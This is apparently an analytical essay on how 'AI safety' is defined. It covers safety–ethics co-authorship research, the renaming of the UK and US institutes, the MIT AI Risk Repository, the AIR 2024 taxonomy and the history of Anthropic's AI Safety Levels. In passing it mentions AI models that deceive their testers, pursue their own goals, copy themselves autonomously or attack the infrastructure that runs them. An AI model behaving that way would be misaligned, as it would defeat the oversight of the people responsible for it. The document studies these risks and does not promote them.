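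Chen's precedent is the Truman administration's promise of a "right to safety" for Black Americans threatened by white mobs. The political scientist Naomi Murakawa argues that officials defined the danger as "lawless" violence, which led them to modernise the police and leave police violence largely unchallenged. One case from the 1940s can't show that AI policy will go the same way, but it does illustrate a drawback that Wang underplays. Wang hopes that treating safety as a boundary object will reopen the argument over what it means, but people can have that argument for years without discussing problems that nobody would call safety problems.

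Chen also reports a suggestion by Ahmed and colleagues that "AI safety" may refer to a community rather than a concept, namely a well-funded and well-connected group of people concerned with existential risk. On this view, outsiders who adopt the phrase add to that group's influence. Whether the label joins different communities or belongs to one of them depends partly on who works with whom, and there is some evidence on that.

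### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. In their account, safety researchers study deceptive behaviour, loss of control and existential risk, and ethics researchers study bias, accountability and other present harms. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. They then had a language model discard papers that matched a keyword but belonged to neither field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

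A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list. By this measure, 44.6% of the papers were pure safety, 45.9% were pure ethics, and only 9.5% matched keywords from both lists.

Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. If two groups of roughly this size paired up at random, about 50% of collaborations would stay within a group, so the separation is real. But their percentages are consistent only if the calculation leaves out every collaboration that involves an author with a mixed record, and 51% of these authors had one. The 83.1% figure therefore describes the specialists on each side and omits the people most likely to work across the divide. The mixed group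 is also loosely defined, since a single keyword from the other list was enough to put an author in it.

The claim about bridges between safety and ethics research is weaker than it looks. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, but the figures in the results are for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authorship that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors, the figure was still 86.4%. For the top 1%, it was 58.0% in the real network and 52.9% in the shuffled one. Most of this concentration seems to arise because a few prolific people connect everybody in a co-authorship network, whatever they study.

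They also found, more persuasively, that only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher could be linked in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

Roytburg and Miller think two objections keep the camps apart. Ethics researchers complain that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers complain that calls for justice are too general for an engineer to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller recommend shared tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat social groups fairly. They also suggest that ethics researchers could audit models for bias with the tools safety researchers use to examine the inside of a model. Unlike the phrase "AI safety", a shared test would give the two groups something like Grinnell's specimen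 form.

Co-authorship is a demanding measure of cooperation, and Grinnell's collectors would not have met it. Safety and ethics researchers might use each other's datasets and findings without publishing together. Roytburg and Miller deliberately left out citations, so their study can't show whether they do. Their division of the literature does suggest that researchers usually use "safety" among themselves to refer to one camp, and that mainly politicians and officials use it in the broad sense that covers both.

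The label may do more to connect institutions than to connect researchers concerned about rogue AI with those who study bias. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, describes AI safety as a trading zone between universities, AI companies, non-profits and governments. The planned study covers technical experiments that make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible, collaborations on safety publications, and job advertisements for safety positions. Someone with both academic and industry credentials could be an important go-between in this zone and still never work with anyone who studies bias. If so, the label would support plenty of cooperation, but among people who already understand it in much the same way.

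### Concept creep

Some engineers think the word "safety" now covers too much. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) borrows the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of words connected with harm. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, which Haslam calls horizontal creep. It also came to include milder acts, such as unintentional or one-off aggression, which he calls vertical creep.

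Fearnley and Habli measure how far "safety" has moved from its meaning in safety science, where a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The acceptable level of risk depends on the industry and the use, so the same component might be safe in one machine and unsafe in another. The harms are mostly direct and physical, though they include severe psychological injury. International standards for electronic safety systems and for cars use a similar definition, and engineers can test a design against it.

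Fearnley and Habli argue that AI safety has crept horizontally, to systemic injustice such as discrimination in lending and to existential risk, and vertically, to milder effects on health, including the anxiety or dependence that some people develop from talking to chatbots. They attribute much of this to the technology. A chatbot can discuss almost anything with millions of people, whereas a nuclear plant's control system had a fixed job and well-understood ways of failing.

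The philosopher John Tasioulas objected to this breadth after the 2023 summit, whose declaration included human rights and the United Nations' development goals in safety. He complained that safety now covered "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the American workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and find new jobs for laid-off workers. An agency with that remit would have too much to do and no clear way to tell whether it had succeeded. Fearnley and Habli add that a company could present general improvements in a model as progress on safety.

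They don't conclude that the creep is bad overall. A wider concept can draw attention to harms that a narrow assessment would miss, and it can make people state what they mean. Their example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry developed the practice more than sixty years ago. If "safe" might refer to crashes, bias or emotional dependence, the broad word does little damage in a safety case, because the developer has to specify in writing which harms the case covers, for whom, and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

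*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* treats the field's ambiguities as "productive features" of a space between established fields. People from a university and a company may be able to start working together because nobody has yet decided what counts as safety expertise. This is a reasonable defence of ambiguity among researchers, who can sort out their differences as they go. Ambiguity is less helpful to someone who relies on a public body to prevent a particular harm and needs to know whether that harm is within its remit.

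The word "creep" is also a problem because it suggests that safety had one original meaning and moved away from it. If Wang is right about Wiener, the fear of uncontrollable machines has its own history and did not grow out of engineering standards. Human extinction also fits the baseline rather well, since death is the clearest harm to health. Fearnley and Habli reply in effect that existential risk includes the loss of human agency, which no engineering standard covers. The difference in evidence seems at least as important, since engineers can estimate how often brakes fail from records of past failures, but no one has comparable records for the end of civilisation.

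### Governments change the word

The UK created its AI Safety Institute around the time of the 2023 summit and gave it a broad remit. The government's introduction to the institute, quoted by Fearnley and Habli, counted "biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination" among the matters relevant to safety. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

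In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle's department would handle bias through other programmes, including one that supports new technical and social methods for reducing discrimination. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and was told to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

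Kyle kept one part of the old agenda intact when he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country could not afford to ignore this. The new name therefore covered most of what "safety" meant in SB 1047 but left out much of what it meant in the Blueprint.

Ministers nevertheless presented the institute's focus as unchanged. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters that its focus "from the start has been on security", according to Fortune (2025). These statements may fairly describe how the staff had spent their time, but not the published remit, which had promised work on discrimination. Anyone who had relied on that promise could no longer do so, even if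 the institute's laboratories carried on as before.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted one critic, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The institute, a British research organisation, had asked in 2023 for a broad official definition of AI safety. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected to the closer ties with defence and warned that advanced models have weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security.

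The AI Security Institute no longer has "safety" in its name, but its work still extends beyond military and cyber risks. In 2026 it gave its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and its featured research included a large study of how chatbots persuade people as well as tests of models' hacking abilities.

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation" and made it the industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate dangerous capabilities, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. New or more prominent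 tasks included assessing rival countries' AI and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Unlike Kyle's letter, the list of tasks did not mention models that escape human control.

People disagreed about how much had changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the commercial potential of AI, with some safety evaluation continuing. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, included a statement welcoming the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Both descriptions fit the list of tasks, which includes weapons tests as well as the promotion of industry.

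The American center's name did not last long either. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Existing legal definitions stayed in place for the time being, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition.

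The replacement term, "super intelligence", soon had two meanings. The order applies it to AI in general. Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, written for a Washington think tank that also adopted the term, reserves it for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways. The paper contrasts these agents with chess engines and spam filters, which "artificial intelligence" also covers. An official reading a think-tank paper on "super intelligence policy" would therefore have to check which systems it is about.

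ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. For anyone who wants to know how safe a model is, the halt in publishing matters more than either of the centre's new names. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on how safely certain systems performed. Officials had also asked the staff to report informally to an office of the White House. The centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Its published reports had let outsiders see what it counted as a safety problem, whatever the government called the subject, and without those reports outsiders can't check what it means by the term.

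### Two meanings of "AI security"

"Security" can mean the protection of AI systems or protection from them, though it sounds more definite than "safety". In the first sense, a company secures its model against thieves, spies and people who tamper with its training data. In the second, a government protects the public from someone who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers or make a weapon. A developer could provide one kind of protection without the other. It could prevent anyone from stealing its model and still sell access to a customer who uses it to plan a biological attack, or it could train the model to refuse every dangerous request and then lose a copy to a foreign intelligence service, which might remove the refusals.

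The Commerce Department's statement used both senses without distinguishing them, telling CAISI to improve "the security of AI systems" and also to evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security. The British name has caused a narrower misunderstanding. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* told its computer security readers that the institute would now be devoted to countering AI cyber threats, but Kyle's list also included biological weapons, fraud and child abuse.

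The two kinds of security need different staff. Computer security engineers are needed to protect a model from theft, and biologists to judge whether it could help someone make a pathogen. A minister who funds "AI security" could pay for only one and believe that both were covered.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for the field, prepared with help from more than 20 people in industry, government and research. It covers both senses of AI security and lists harmonised terminology as a priority. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, so they have a commercial reason to favour a wide field, but they are right that people in it need to know which kind of security they are discussing. The agenda also includes a danger that fits neither sense neatly, in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that runs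 it. The company's security staff would then have to treat the system they were supposed to protect as an intruder.

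## The MIT AI Risk Repository and the search for one list of risks

People who can't agree on what "AI safety" covers can drop the phrase and list the individual risks instead. By 2024 companies, academics and public bodies had written dozens of such lists, but some sorted risks by cause and others by harm, and words such as "privacy" didn't have a consistent meaning across them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Queensland and elsewhere tried to combine the lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) introduced a free database of 777 risks from 43 documents, with two taxonomies for sorting them.

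The database has more than doubled since. Its home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reports over 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, and the current version of the paper reports 1,725 risks. The Initiative's *About Us* page still has the previous totals of 1,600 risks and 65 frameworks. The database is also a repository in Star and Griesemer's sense, like the museum's specimen collection.

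### Building the list

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for papers that proposed a classification of AI risks. Two researchers screened the results with software that used their decisions to choose which paper to show them next. One of their conditions for stopping was that the software had shown them four key papers. It showed them three but ranked the fourth several thousand places further down. When they switched to a different ranking model, the missing paper was among its first two suggestions.

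This check could only catch papers the researchers already had in mind, so they also followed citations in both directions and asked the people who wrote the papers they had found what was missing. They accepted only documents in English that covered several kinds of risk and more than one industry or place. A taxonomy devoted to medical diagnosis, for example, would not qualify. The team still decides what to include, and between March and December 2025 it accepted nine of the 78 recommendations it received.

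The researchers copied each risk as its source presented it and tried not to guess at the intended meaning. They used a method called best-fit synthesis, in which they chose the published taxonomy closest to what they wanted, sorted the risks with it, and changed its categories until the remaining risks fit too. A single taxonomy didn't work because some sources explained how a risk comes about and others named the harm. For example, "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" describes a cause and doesn't correspond to any one harm.

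To classify causes, the team started from a 2016 system by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and ended with three questions. Did a human or an AI system cause the risk? Was the outcome intended? Did the risk arise before or after deployment (when people outside the developer start using the product)? Each question also has the answer "other", for cases that are unclear or fit both answers.

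To classify harms, the repository's team started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. Many of the risks that did not fit these areas concerned failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and races between developers that governments fail to control, so the team added a seventh domain and several subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains (shortened) | Share of the first 43 documents that covered the domain |
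|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 71% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 44% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 68% |
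| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 41% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 73% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks (added after the first release) | 76% |

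Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from someone else's taxonomy means seeing every later source through its categories. The first six domains are still recognisably Weidinger's six areas, and the fear that machines will escape human control is in the domain they added afterwards.

Suppose a campaign worker uses a chatbot to write fake news about an opponent. A person makes the decision, so the cause is human. The worker aims to deceive voters, so the outcome is intentional, and the chatbot is already on the market, so the timing is post-deployment. The domain is harder to choose because fake news could go under misinformation or malicious actors, and the team puts each risk only in the most relevant category. The taxonomy's entry for false information describes systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently, so the best place for this risk is "disinformation, surveillance, and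 influence at scale", under malicious actors.

If the chatbot had instead invented the same story in reply to an honest question, the cause would be AI, the outcome would be unintentional and the domain would be misinformation. Voters might read an identical article in both cases. Separating the two cases is useful because banning a dishonest customer doesn't stop a model from making things up. But someone who filtered the database for misinformation would find the chatbot's mistake and not the campaign worker's misuse.

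### Counting risks

In the first release, the average document covered about a third of the 23 subdomains. The broadest, a report on AI assistants by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, covered 16. Coverage is similar across 74 frameworks, with an average of eight subdomains out of 24 and a maximum of 20.

A list that pools other lists will be longer than most of them, so low coverage is partly a result of the method. The low coverage is still informative because the team had already excluded documents about a single risk or industry. The remaining documents aimed to cover AI risk generally, yet a company that used one as its checklist would typically have no heading for two-thirds of the subdomains.

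The total number of risks means much less, because the database counts entries and several sources may describe the same danger. For instance, it includes three related taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues. Sources also differ in how finely they divide their subject, and an author who splits one danger into ten adds ten entries instead of one. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), nine frameworks added in April 2025 brought about 600 entries, or roughly 67 each, whereas the original 43 documents had averaged 18.

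The percentages have the same weakness. Originally, 51% of entries attributed the risk to AI systems and 34% to humans, while the current figures are 42% and 38%. The causes of harm need not have changed, because the percentages record how authors describe risks and the team had added work by new authors.

### One word for two risks, two words for one

The repository is meant to reduce two kinds of confusion that Slattery and colleagues find in writing about AI risk. Psychologists call them the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two things differ because they have different names.

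Jangle is easy to produce. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, let a language model make up its own labels for 96 mentions of AI risk. The model produced 107 labels, many of them minor variants of one another. The researchers grouped these into eight themes, without which they could not practically have tracked a risk from one year to the next. Jangle also encourages people to write new taxonomies of harms that others have already classified.

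Jingle is usually more dangerous because it can pass for agreement. Two people may both promise to work on "AI security" and go away satisfied, although each means something different by it. If neither realises this, the phrase only looks like a boundary object.

Merging labels to fix jangle can cause jingle. Whoever merges two labels has to decide that they mean the same thing, and a heading broad enough to cover many sources will cover different dangers. The repository's subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation includes students who plagiarise with AI, criminals who impersonate someone for money, and people who make humiliating sexual images. The woman in Kamala Harris's speech, whose partner threatened her with deepfakes, would come under the same heading as an undergraduate who cheated on an essay. Another subdomain ranges from cheaper malware to nuclear weapons, so a company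 that had dealt only with malware could truthfully report that it had taken steps on that subdomain.

Slattery and colleagues define a risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. This definition covers both remote possibilities and daily nuisances, and they acknowledge that the repository doesn't capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. Neither taxonomy classifies risks by who is harmed, so readers can filter the database for unintentional harms that AI systems cause after deployment, but not for harms that fall mainly on people who never chose to use the system.

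These omissions are reasonable in a catalogue, but they make the repository less suited to some of the uses its makers suggest. The paper says that the repository can help regulators specify what vague terms such as "high-risk AI systems" mean, and that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. A regulator can't work out which risks are high from a list that omits severity. An organisation that wrote a paragraph on each of the 24 subdomains would show that it had considered them, which has some value, but it might have spent as much effort on trivial risks as on grave ones. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which proposes a rival scheme for auditors, calls the repository a map of the territory and "not a tool for traversing it", because the repository doesn't show how to measure any one risk.

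Two users may also put the same risk in different places. Three members of the team sorted the risks, with one person deciding on each risk and raising doubtful cases with the others. The team has not tested whether outsiders would reach the same answers, which is the most important missing test for a list meant to let strangers exchange information.

People already describe the scheme differently. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks, adopted the 24 subdomains partly because they are "designed to be mutually exclusive", but Slattery and colleagues write that many risks span several domains or subdomains. The confusion may come from the coding rule, which assigns each risk to one place even where the headings overlap. The mistake matters little in *Unmitigated?*, where a passage could receive several labels, but it could mislead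 anyone who adds up the headings as if they were separate risks. The subdomain numbers are also unreliable, since 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons in the 2024 paper but fraud on the website.

### What companies and governments prohibited in 2024

The repository draws largely on research papers, which are not binding. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by Yi Zeng, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, instead builds its taxonomy from rules, using eight government policies from the EU, the United States and mainland China, and 16 policies in which nine AI developers state what customers may not do. The researchers read every line themselves, because a language model might have invented something, and grouped the specific prohibitions into broader ones. The taxonomy has four tiers, with 314 detailed categories at the bottom, grouped into 45, then 16, then four.

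Zeng and colleagues produced 132 of their 314 categories by combining lists. They paired each way of violating privacy with each type of sensitive data, which gave 72 categories. They also paired three discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, which gave another 60. Adding one more protected characteristic would have raised the total by three without identifying a new kind of danger.

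Zeng and colleagues compared the companies mainly at the tier with 45 categories. Every company's policies mentioned privacy violations, sensitive data, harassment and crime in general. Child sexual abuse material, paid sexual content and the celebration of suffering were each mentioned in all but one of the 13 sets of documents. But companies that used the same heading often prohibited different things under it. Zeng and colleagues found 11 kinds of harassment, including threats, trolling and publishing someone's private details, and no company listed more than six.

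Four categories appeared only in the policies of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu: offensive language, disrupting social order, unfair market practices and fraudulent schemes. Only Stability AI, which is known for image generators, specified non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI's 2024 policy covered discouraging people from voting. No company prohibited using AI to disempower workers, for example through excessive surveillance, although President Biden's 2023 executive order warned against such uses.

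A company may prohibit conduct that its policy doesn't list as a separate category. Mistral, a French developer, had no specific rules on societal harms and relied on a broad ban on illegal content. A longer list isn't always better, either. Zeng and colleagues point out that some Chinese prohibitions, such as the one on "subverting state power", amount to censorship. A universal list compiled from government prohibitions would have to include criticism of the government as a risk, unless its compilers chose which governments' concerns to include.

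European rules mentioned 23 of the 45 categories, but the AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven. Many of the rest appeared in recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims. Only the European texts addressed systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty, and only the American order addressed the treatment of workers. Chinese regulations were often more detailed than the European or American texts.

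Zeng and colleagues left out the safety frameworks in which companies say when a model would be too dangerous to release, so their comparison covers what users might do with a model and little of what developers feared from the model itself. It also reflects only 2024. OpenAI had already removed specific entries on military use and depictions of violence between its 2023 and 2024 policies. When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the category on workers lost its only source among the 24 documents.

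### Checking a thousand laws against one list

A common list lets researchers compare documents written without reference to each other. For each risk, *Regulating AI* (2026) compared the share of reports by AI committees in American states that mentioned it with the share of the repository's sources that did. The paper used the repository to represent research on human-computer interaction, although the repository does not come from that field. The repository's team built a companion taxonomy of ways to reduce risk, described in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025). The taxonomy covers 815 of the 831 measures the team collected. Credo AI, a governance company, used both taxonomies in a framework that connects regulations to the controls a business can adopt.

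The most ambitious of these projects compares the list with the law. For *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which maintains AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. They compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents by the risks, industries and other matters each covered. An update in April 2026 extended the map to over 1,000 documents.

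Six documents are weak evidence that a model can be trusted with a thousand, especially since they have to represent everything from short bills to technical standards. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has evaluated the method's reliability and uses spot checks to correct mistakes, but its systematic validation study is still under way. It also warns that the model tends to overstate a document's coverage if the text contains language about governance.

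One such mistake invalidated a headline finding. The pilot reported "governance failure" as one of the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* later noted that the model had interpreted the term too poorly for the result to be usable. The taxonomy uses the term for rules and oversight that fail to keep up with AI. Almost any AI bill discusses rules and oversight, and the model probably counted that as coverage of their failure. This is another example of the jingle fallacy, this time in how the software applied the common list. The current page still ranks governance failure among the most covered risks, with only the general warning about governance language.

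The results for the other most-covered subdomains are more believable. Many documents deal with attacks on AI systems, unreliable performance, privacy and lack of transparency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists five subdomains with the least coverage: AI welfare, risks from interactions between AI systems, the devaluation of human effort, the concentration of power, and environmental harm.

Researchers had also written little about AI welfare, which appeared in only 2% of the repository's original documents. But 37% of those documents discussed the concentration of power and 32% environmental harm. On these two subjects, the map shows a gap between research and lawmaking that would be hard to see without a common list.

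The gap may be smaller than it looks. AGORA collects documents that directly address AI, so it could leave out a competition law that restrains a dominant AI company, or a permit that limits a data centre's use of water. Most of the archive consists of American government documents in English, chiefly federal, and many are proposals, so a risk can score well because members of Congress keep introducing bills about it that never pass. The team asks readers to treat the scores as signs of broad patterns. A lawmaker could sensibly use them to decide what to look into next, but should read the laws before concluding that one is missing.

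### Giving up on a universal list

In 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define when a severe risk would become intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to help them and governments set that threshold, which was a more demanding use for a taxonomy. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they first tried to resolve the incoherence among existing taxonomies. They compiled lists, including the MIT repository and AIR 2024, and tried to select from them. Eventually they "abandoned the search for an elusive universal taxonomy" and came to see the differences between the lists as useful evidence.

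In the sociology of risk, a risk involves a source of danger, something of value that it threatens, and somebody who connects the two. When a language model states falsehoods, its developer may worry about the brand and about losing customers. A company that builds on the model may worry that it can't make its product reliable because the developer hasn't disclosed the training data. A user may come to depend on wrong answers, and a news organisation may fear that the public will stop trusting any source. A list with one entry for "hallucination" would make these four parties appear to agree, although they want to protect different things.

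They also cite the sociologists Christian von Scheve and Markus Lange, who observe that a possible harm is a risk to whoever makes the decision and a danger to those who have to live with it. Raman and colleagues apply this distinction to the graded danger levels in companies' safety frameworks, which they think reflect how much risk the developers are willing to take. They judge that harm becomes intolerable well before the top levels of those scales.

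The hallucination example doesn't rule out a common list. The repository has separate headings for false information, overreliance and the pollution of the information ecosystem, which can accommodate most of the four worries. But no set of headings can determine how bad each problem must become before somebody has to act, which is what Raman and colleagues needed to know. Their objection applies much more strongly to using a shared list to make decisions than to using it to find things. They accept that a standard taxonomy would have immense benefits for comparing and reporting risks, provided it took account of national, cultural and organisational attitudes.

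They chose eight categories for their purpose: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy; persuasion and manipulation; deception; toxicity; discrimination; and socioeconomic disruption. They say openly that the list is incomplete and that its categories overlap. They recommended principles for setting a threshold in any category, such as comparing the risk with a suitable baseline, leaving a margin of safety, and involving people other than the developer. Three worked cases, on weapons, models that deceive their testers, and AI-generated misinformation, show how the principles apply to very different harms.

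This approach lets readers see who chose the categories and for what purpose. Earlier lists still influenced it, since the group picked its eight categories partly because they already featured in most developers' and governments' policies. Its first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. The group added discrimination and economic disruption after discussions with outside experts, including Risto Uuk, one of the repository's authors. Environmental harm is still not among the eight, although the group says in a footnote it can't be dismissed.

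## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework from an AI company. In it, Anthropic tried to settle in advance how capable a model could become before it needed stronger safeguards, and put models and safeguards on one numbered scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the eight revisions since then. Anthropic still uses the name "ASL-3", but with a different meaning, and it no longer defines levels for future models.

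### A scale from the laboratory

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for work with microbes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health describe four levels, each stricter than the last. Students can grow harmless bacteria on an open bench at level 1, while researchers who handle Ebola at level 4 may work in sealed suits with their own air supply.

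In the 2023 policy, ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which might repeat dangerous information but gave an attacker little that a search engine would not. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree.

Anthropic kept the idea from biosafety levels that precautions should increase with danger and be ready before the dangerous work begins. It also kept the numbers, which people in different jobs can use without much explanation. A builder can treat biosafety level 3 as a specification for a laboratory's doors and ventilation, and a biologist can treat it as a limit on which experiments to run. At Anthropic, a security engineer could treat ASL-3 as a list of controls to build, and a manager could treat it as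 a condition for a launch.

The biosafety levels are based on much better evidence than Anthropic's scale. Health officials know which microbes have infected laboratory staff, how they spread and whether a vaccine exists. In 2023 nobody had a similar record for ASL-3 models, because no such models existed yet. A model can also gain abilities after training, when users find better prompts or connect it to other software, whereas a microbe stays much the same while people study it. Public agencies wrote the biosafety levels for other people's laboratories, but Anthropic tested its own products against a scale it had written itself.

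Biologists sort microbes into risk groups by how dangerous they are. A laboratory then chooses a set of precautions, called a biosafety level, to suit the work. It might handle a patient's sample containing tuberculosis at level 2 but grow the bacteria at level 3. Anthropic at first used the same number for a class of models and for the safeguards they required, so "ASL-3" could refer to a dangerous ability or to the protection against it.

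### If-then commitments

In an assessment of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) explains that it built the policy on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, for example in the biology needed for weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. An employee who expected dangerous models within two years and one who expected none for decades could both support such a rule, because the expensive safeguards would apply only if the models arrived.

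An if-then rule needs a test that triggers it and a list of safeguards that then apply. Anthropic wrote detailed lists of safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't know which safeguards would suit models several generations away, and it hoped to define them later. It promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had developed models at the level below.

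Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment of a new model after a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Six months of improvements in how people refined and prompted models also triggered an assessment. Staff had to map the likely threats and test versions of the model without its safety training, since an attacker might steal the model or get past its safeguards. If they couldn't then show that the model was well below a threshold, the company would act as though it had crossed it.

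The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow either one's judgement and try to clarify the wording in the next update.

Anthropic publicly defined its weapons threshold as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It measured this help against what the same people could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. It also kept a more precise list of abilities that would count, which it treated as sensitive but planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Publishing the list would have been reckless because it could have helped weapon-makers, but without it the public couldn't tell exactly what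 Anthropic was testing for.

### What "ASL" referred to

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models and kept it only for groups of safeguards. It introduced the term "capability threshold" for the abilities that made those safeguards necessary. This brought the scale closer to the biosafety levels it was modeled on, which describe precautions rather than microbes.

The same revision relaxed a 2023 rule under which a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. This ability became a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing instead. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it now believed the ability, at the level first considered, did not require ASL-3. That may well be right, but it is difficult for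 outsiders to tell whether a company has learned something or found its own rule inconvenient. Anthropic's change log at least records which rule changed and the company's stated reason.

By March 2025, the numbers of Anthropic's capability thresholds no longer matched those of its safety levels. A new threshold labelled "AI R&D-4" covered models that could do the work of a junior researcher at the company, but it required ASL-3 security. "AI R&D-5" required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A single number can't describe both abilities of a model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at running experiments on other models, as some might be.

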